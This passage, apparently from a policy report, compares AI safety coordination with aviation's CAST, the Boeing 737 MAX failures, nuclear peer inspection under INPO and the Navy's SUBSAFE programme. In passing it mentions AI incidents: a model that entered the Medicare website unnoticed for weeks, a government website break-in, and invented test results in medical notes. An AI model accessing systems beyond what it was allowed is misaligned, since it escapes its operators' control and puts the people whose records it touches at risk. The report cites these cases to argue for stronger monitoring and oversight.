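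But tests of that kind leave out the doctor and the patient. Dobbe's approach starts with them and works back to what the model must do. This makes technical testing more useful because testers learn which errors matter. For a dosing product, nurses might explain that a tenfold error is easy to miss for one drug and obvious for another, and the testers could then focus on the first drug.

To learn this, evaluators need access to hospitals as well as developers. Brundage and colleagues accept that high-risk settings need their own assessments, but their scheme does not cover companies that only deploy other firms' models. Even an AAL-4 audit of a developer could therefore leave out how a hospital uses the model.

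## What do other high-risk fields show about coordination?

Proposals for auditing AI companies are too new to have a track record, but airlines and nuclear plants have worked on safety with their competitors, regulators and unions for decades. Dobbe noted in 2022 that AI research and policy had not yet absorbed what such fields had learned about automated systems. Much of these fields' success, however, depended on conditions that may not hold for AI.

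### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people. A White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years, and in 1997 the FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to meet that target. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described how CAST worked (Flight Safety Foundation, 2007). CAST's members included the FAA, NASA, Boeing, Airbus, airline associations, and unions of pilots and air traffic controllers.

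The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) has two chairs, one from government and one from industry. Every member sends a senior official with the authority to commit it to specific actions, so the others can expect agreements to lead to action. Membership is voluntary, discussions are confidential, and nobody may pass on sensitive data without the owner's consent.

CAST began with crashes in which the crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. One team took ten well-documented cases, reconstructed the events, listed what people had done wrong or failed to do, and scored possible remedies for effectiveness. A second team asked whether each remedy was technically possible, affordable and acceptable to the public, and whether it could be adopted without a long wait for new regulations. The final plan stated who would do what, by when and at what cost. Later teams used the same method for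 other accidents.

| Type of accident | Remedies considered | Projects or groups of projects that resulted |
|---|---|---|
| Flying a working aircraft into the ground | 106 | 8 |
| Approach and landing | 192 | 5 |
| Loss of control in flight | 292 | 3 |
| Turbulence | 30 | 4 |
| Runway incursions | 22 | 7 |

A permanent group of analysts ranks the projects. It scores each past accident for severity and estimates how much each project would have reduced the risk of that accident. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team measures risk in "full planeload equivalents". An accident that kills everyone on board counts as 1, and an accident that kills half of them counts as 0.5. The team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) covers 65 accidents, which add up to only 13.9 planeloads. With a common unit, a union that wants better training and a manufacturer that prefers a new cockpit warning can at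 least compare the two proposals.

### Did CAST cause the 83% fall?

*Out Front on Airline Safety* (FAA, 2018) reports that the fatality risk of US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It does not explain the calculation, and it credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities as well as CAST. Matthews had earlier estimated a reduction of 73% by the end of the 2007 fiscal year. That figure is the share of the risk in past accidents that CAST's projects would have removed, assuming they work as intended.

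Flying was already getting safer before CAST. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which looked at other industries for its 2011 report, found that major airline accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew ten- to twentyfold. That works out to a 60% to 70% drop in accidents per flight every ten years. If that trend had continued, 30% to 40% of the risk would have remained after CAST's first decade. By the FAA's figure, 17% remained, about half as much.

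This comparison is rough, because one figure counts accidents and the other weighs them by deaths. Progress had probably slowed by the 1990s, since the change from propellers to jets was long over, and that makes CAST's decade look better. But CAST's baseline years, 1987 to 1996, include most of the cluster of crashes that led to its creation, and some improvement was likely after such a bad run even without intervention. With so few accidents, the result also depends on the end date. Just after the decade ended, in February 2009, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, killing everyone on board.

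Terrain warning systems are another possible explanation. They alert pilots who are flying too close to the ground, and the Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that no aircraft with a working system had ever crashed that way. The FAA made them compulsory for US airliners, but CAST had also backed them and helped keep them useful. When pilots began ignoring the warnings, data shared by airlines showed what was causing the false alarms behind the problem, and CAST developed two projects that reduced them.

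CAST therefore probably deserves some of the credit, though nobody can say how much. It was also a fairly easy test of cooperation. The hard part of the public good problem is getting members to give things up for everyone else's benefit, and CAST's members seldom had to give up much. Matthews put the cost of the plan at $540 million over 13 years and the savings at more than $670 million a year, partly because CAST turned down projects that promised little safety for the money.

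CAST also needed a common measure of failure and a technology that changes slowly enough for past crashes to help predict future ones. AI has neither. Hospitals, developers and regulators have no common unit for comparing an invented blood test with a break-in at a government website, and the model behind last year's incident may no longer be in use. A narrower version of CAST's approach could work. For instance, hospitals could agree to count wrong drug names per thousand AI-written notes and keep counting when the vendor changes its model.

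### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing and the FAA both belonged to CAST while they were certifying the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases new flight control software, MCAS, received false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Neither crash appears in CAST's US figures, because both airlines were foreign.

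The FAA has long allowed some of a manufacturer's own employees to approve technical data on its behalf. In 2011 the Deepwater Horizon commission praised this as a good example of government and industry "sharing" experts. The arrangement makes sense because a regulator can rarely hire as many specialists as the company it oversees. But the employees who approve the data still work for the company, and the regulator depends on them to pass on bad news.

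In the case of the MAX, Boeing did not pass on enough information. It changed MCAS during development so that each activation could move the aircraft's tail surface about four times as far as first planned. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know how much the system's role had grown, and they agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived these officials, though a jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud. Describing MCAS frankly could have been expensive for Boeing, which had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

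Kroll and colleagues criticise Boeing's evidence from a military tanker that used a version of MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX. The evidence was weak because the tanker's version took readings from two sensors, while the 737 MAX's relied on one. AI developers may be tempted to rely on old results in the same way when they put a tested model into a new product.

After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, in Ethiopia, China's regulator grounded the MAX within a day, and most others followed before the FAA did. This supports the case for overlapping regulators, though they acted too late to prevent the second crash.

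The FAA had the legal power to refuse to certify the aircraft, but it failed because it lacked an independent understanding of the design and how it had changed. Governments now have some of that expertise for AI in bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, but the institute examines models only by agreement. No US agency can refuse to certify a model. Under the EU's AI Act, many providers of high-risk systems will assess their own products, and a regulator that accepts their paperwork without testing the systems could miss a change like the one to MCAS. AI developers also change their products far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft.

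### How nuclear plants came to police one another

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside stricter public regulation. That December the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose board was mostly utility chief executives.

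Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on well over a hundred interviews, describes how the Three Mile Island accident changed the American nuclear industry. Before the accident, each utility had kept largely to itself. Afterwards, utilities understood that a disaster at the worst plant could close the best one, and the book's title refers to this shared danger.

The Deepwater Horizon commission studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) closely as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time of the commission's report, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each inspection team had about 20 people, a third of them permanent inspectors and the rest on loan from other utilities. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more weeks writing and reviewing its report.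 INPO then circulated useful lessons to the whole industry without naming the plant.

Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president met the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. At the dinner, INPO publicly congratulated only the plants with a 1.

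A poor grade from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was expensive as well as embarrassing, because the utilities' mutual insurer charged well-rated plants less. The insurer also required its customers to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever tried the second option. INPO matched the industry's pay, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they were inspecting. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, and each utility's share depended on how many reactors it owned.

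Peer pressure still had limits. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. INPO followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters, but was still not satisfied. The plant closed only in 1987, when the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, ordered it to. An industry panel that INPO convened then condemned the company's recovery plan, and several executives lost their jobs.

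### How much safer did INPO make them?

The average radiation dose among exposed nuclear plant workers fell by more than 90% after Three Mile Island, according to *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), a paper by Stoneturn Consultants for a federal commission. Plants also had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. These are improvements, but low doses in normal operation are not direct evidence that a meltdown is unlikely. In 2002, after the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had been inspecting American plants for about two decades, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining was left to hold back the pressure.

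INPO's effect is also hard to separate from that of public pressure. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces whatever safety culture the industry had to the protest movements, whose members learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants. The accident also led to more regulation and tougher enforcement, but the NRC was not uniformly strong. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a 1996 report by the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements still to be made across 62 or more plants. Some concerned problems that the NRC had declared resolved as early as 1978.

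The public cannot check whether INPO's grades predicted trouble, because INPO shares them only with the utilities' chief executives, their site managers and the insurer. Confidentiality probably makes inspections franker, but it also means the public has to trust an organisation that the industry funds. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised that conflict of interest and the rigour of some inspections.

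In the electricity industry, the same company could face demanding oversight for one danger and weak oversight for another. Utilities opposed regulation of the toxic ash from coal plants and offered a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off. In 2008 a dam holding ash gave way in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons of ash slurry. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear plants under INPO's inspection, but for coal ash it had no inspector with INPO's influence and no regulator with the NRC's powers.

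### Could AI have an INPO?

AI clearly meets one of INPO's conditions, because only a few companies train the most powerful models and they could meet as easily as the 26 utilities did. AI companies share a reputation only in part. A catastrophe might bring strict rules on all of them, but after a smaller scandal customers can move to a rival. Most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies that did not compete for households, so one lost little by lending its engineers to another. An AI developer that lends engineers to inspect a competitor may give away or pick up valuable secrets.

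Oil companies had the same worry about secrets. They also worked in many places with varied technology, whereas nuclear plants had fixed sites and a small number of known designs. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, told the commission that his industry was always moving to new environments and introducing new equipment. AI is closer to oil in this respect, because an expert on last year's models may have to start again with the next ones, while an INPO inspector could apply experience from one reactor to similar ones for twenty years.

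Insurance would be easier to copy. AI developers have no common insurer that can demand an inspection, but a government could require them to buy insurance, and insurers could then ask to see inspection results. Peach Bottom shows why the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would also need a regulator's backing.

An AI standards body should also stay separate from lobbying. The American Petroleum Institute both represented oil companies and wrote safety standards for them. It opposed better incident reporting and a rule that would have required every company to have a complete safety management system. An AI standards body that has to defend its members in Congress would have little reason to publicise their failures.

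### What makes a network effective?

Aviation and nuclear power are single cases with many possible explanations, but researchers on public services have compared several networks at once. In *A Preliminary Theory of Interorganizational Network Effectiveness*, Provan and Milward (1995) studied mental health care in four US cities, where clinics, housing services and other agencies shared responsibility for the same clients. They surveyed and interviewed the agencies, and measured success by outcomes for samples of clients, as reported by the clients, their families and their case managers.

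The most effective network, in Providence, Rhode Island, ran through one core agency, and the state controlled its funding directly. Provan and Milward concluded that coordination through a strong central agency worked better than many links between the members, provided the network had enough money and was stable. Frequent meetings and good relationships between agencies were therefore poor signs of whether patients were getting better care.

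Four cities are too few to prove this. *Combining structure, governance, and context* (2015) tested the theory on 39 crime prevention networks in the Netherlands. The effective ones were centrally integrated, stable and at least three years old, and had either plenty of resources or a separate administrative body. But *What Determines the Effectiveness of Neighborhood Governance Networks?* found no benefit from centralisation. In education, *Network Effectiveness in Context* identified three combinations of conditions associated with better student achievement, two of which included decentralised governance. Stability and resources have somewhat better support than centralisation.

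Whether coordination appears to work also depends on who judges it. Kenis and Provan (2009), in *Towards an exogenous theory of public network performance*, point out that clients, families and case managers judged the four cities' networks differently. They argue that choosing whose view counts is a value judgment that measurement cannot settle. AI coordination may look successful to developers who judge it by how quickly they share technical weaknesses, even if patients still have nobody to tell about an incorrect medical note.

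Kenis and Provan add that a network of health and social services may need three to five years before its clients benefit, so judging it earlier would be unfair. Most AI arrangements are younger than that. The White House Accord is a little over two months old, and the companies it depends on keep changing their partners, owners and products. For now, it would be more reasonable to ask whether the accord's members have kept their promises than whether AI has become safer. Even after several years, AI may have changed too much for anyone to answer the question about safety.

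### Keeping the lights on without anyone in charge

Some fragmented systems have been more reliable than theory predicted. *Systems that Should Have Failed* (de Bruijne and van Eeten, 2007) examined infrastructure that governments had split between competing companies. Two well-known theories of accidents implied that the split would make it less reliable. The study drew on more than 130 interviews and many hours in control rooms, mainly at California's electricity grid operator and the Dutch mobile phone company KPN Mobile.

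During California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001, the grid's operating reserves fell to 1.5% on 125 days. Rolling blackouts occurred on only eight days, for a total of 27 hours. The power lost was at most an hour's supply for every home in the state, within the normal range for the years before the market opened. Between 1996 and 2001, KPN Mobile's customer base grew sevenfold and its number of services grew sixfold, while incidents that affected customers rose by only 50%.

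Operators managed this by relying less on long-term plans and more on last-minute decisions. They improvised where procedures no longer fitted and made informal deals by telephone with people at other companies. Firms that would not normally commit to anything beyond their own business took joint responsibility when a large failure was about to happen.

The grid survived, but de Bruijne and van Eeten put the cost of the crisis to society at $60 billion to $70 billion. California's government also had to step in, which nobody had planned for. Other indicators, such as overloaded transmission lines, showed that the grid was running closer to failure than before. De Bruijne and van Eeten concede that a critic could say it was near failure and stayed reliable by luck. Their findings on reliability rest mainly on two organisations, so the study cannot show how often others fail.

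Last-minute cooperation worked because everyone could see the same danger. A grid operator watches supply and demand on a screen and knows within moments whether a telephone call has helped. The danger can be similarly visible in a public AI emergency, as when companies rushed to repair PHP. But OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice that its model had entered the Medicare website, and many patients never learn that an AI system made an error in their records. People cannot improvise a response to a failure they don't know about. De Bruijne and van Eeten recommend realistic simulations and broad operating experience rather than more and more defences against particular threats. This advice suits AI well, as long as someone also funds the monitoring.

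### When people already know the risk

Better monitoring does not help if an organisation ignores the results. Kroll and colleagues argue that disasters that look like freak accidents often involve dangers somebody had already identified. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers warned repeatedly against launching in the cold. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The bank changed the assumptions in its model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later.

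Hindsight makes this argument look stronger than it is. Large organisations receive many warnings, and investigators go back to find the one that came true. A manager who stopped work for every warning would never launch anything. Still, missing some warnings is hard to excuse. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found 85 very close calls between helicopters and airliners there in the FAA's existing data, from a little over three years. American aviation missed these warnings despite having CAST, confidential reporting and half a century of practice.

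Kroll and colleagues argue that an organisation needs to agree beforehand to treat certain warnings as decisive, so that nobody has to argue for acting on them each time. The US Navy did this after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963. Under its SUBSAFE programme, the manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third office checks compliance. Before the programme, the Navy lost a submarine outside combat every three years or so. It has since lost one, the Scorpion, after the Navy cut short its overhaul and left out safety-critical work to get it back to sea.

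Large technology companies already have a milder form of this rule for keeping their websites running. Engineers and management agree on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will accept over a period. If a service uses up its budget, the company delays new features until the service is reliable again. Executives can overrule the delay, but they have to explain their decision afterwards. Kroll and colleagues think the rule works mainly because leaders have accepted in advance that a reputation for reliability is worth some delay.

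AI developers have the skills and the habit to do the same for safety, and their published thresholds for dangerous capabilities are a start. But developers have less reason to keep to these thresholds, because an outage costs a company money the same day, while much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on other people, perhaps years later. Several developers have also reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a rival does. For a threshold to work as SUBSAFE does, the power to waive it must belong to someone who isn't responsible for delivering the product on time.
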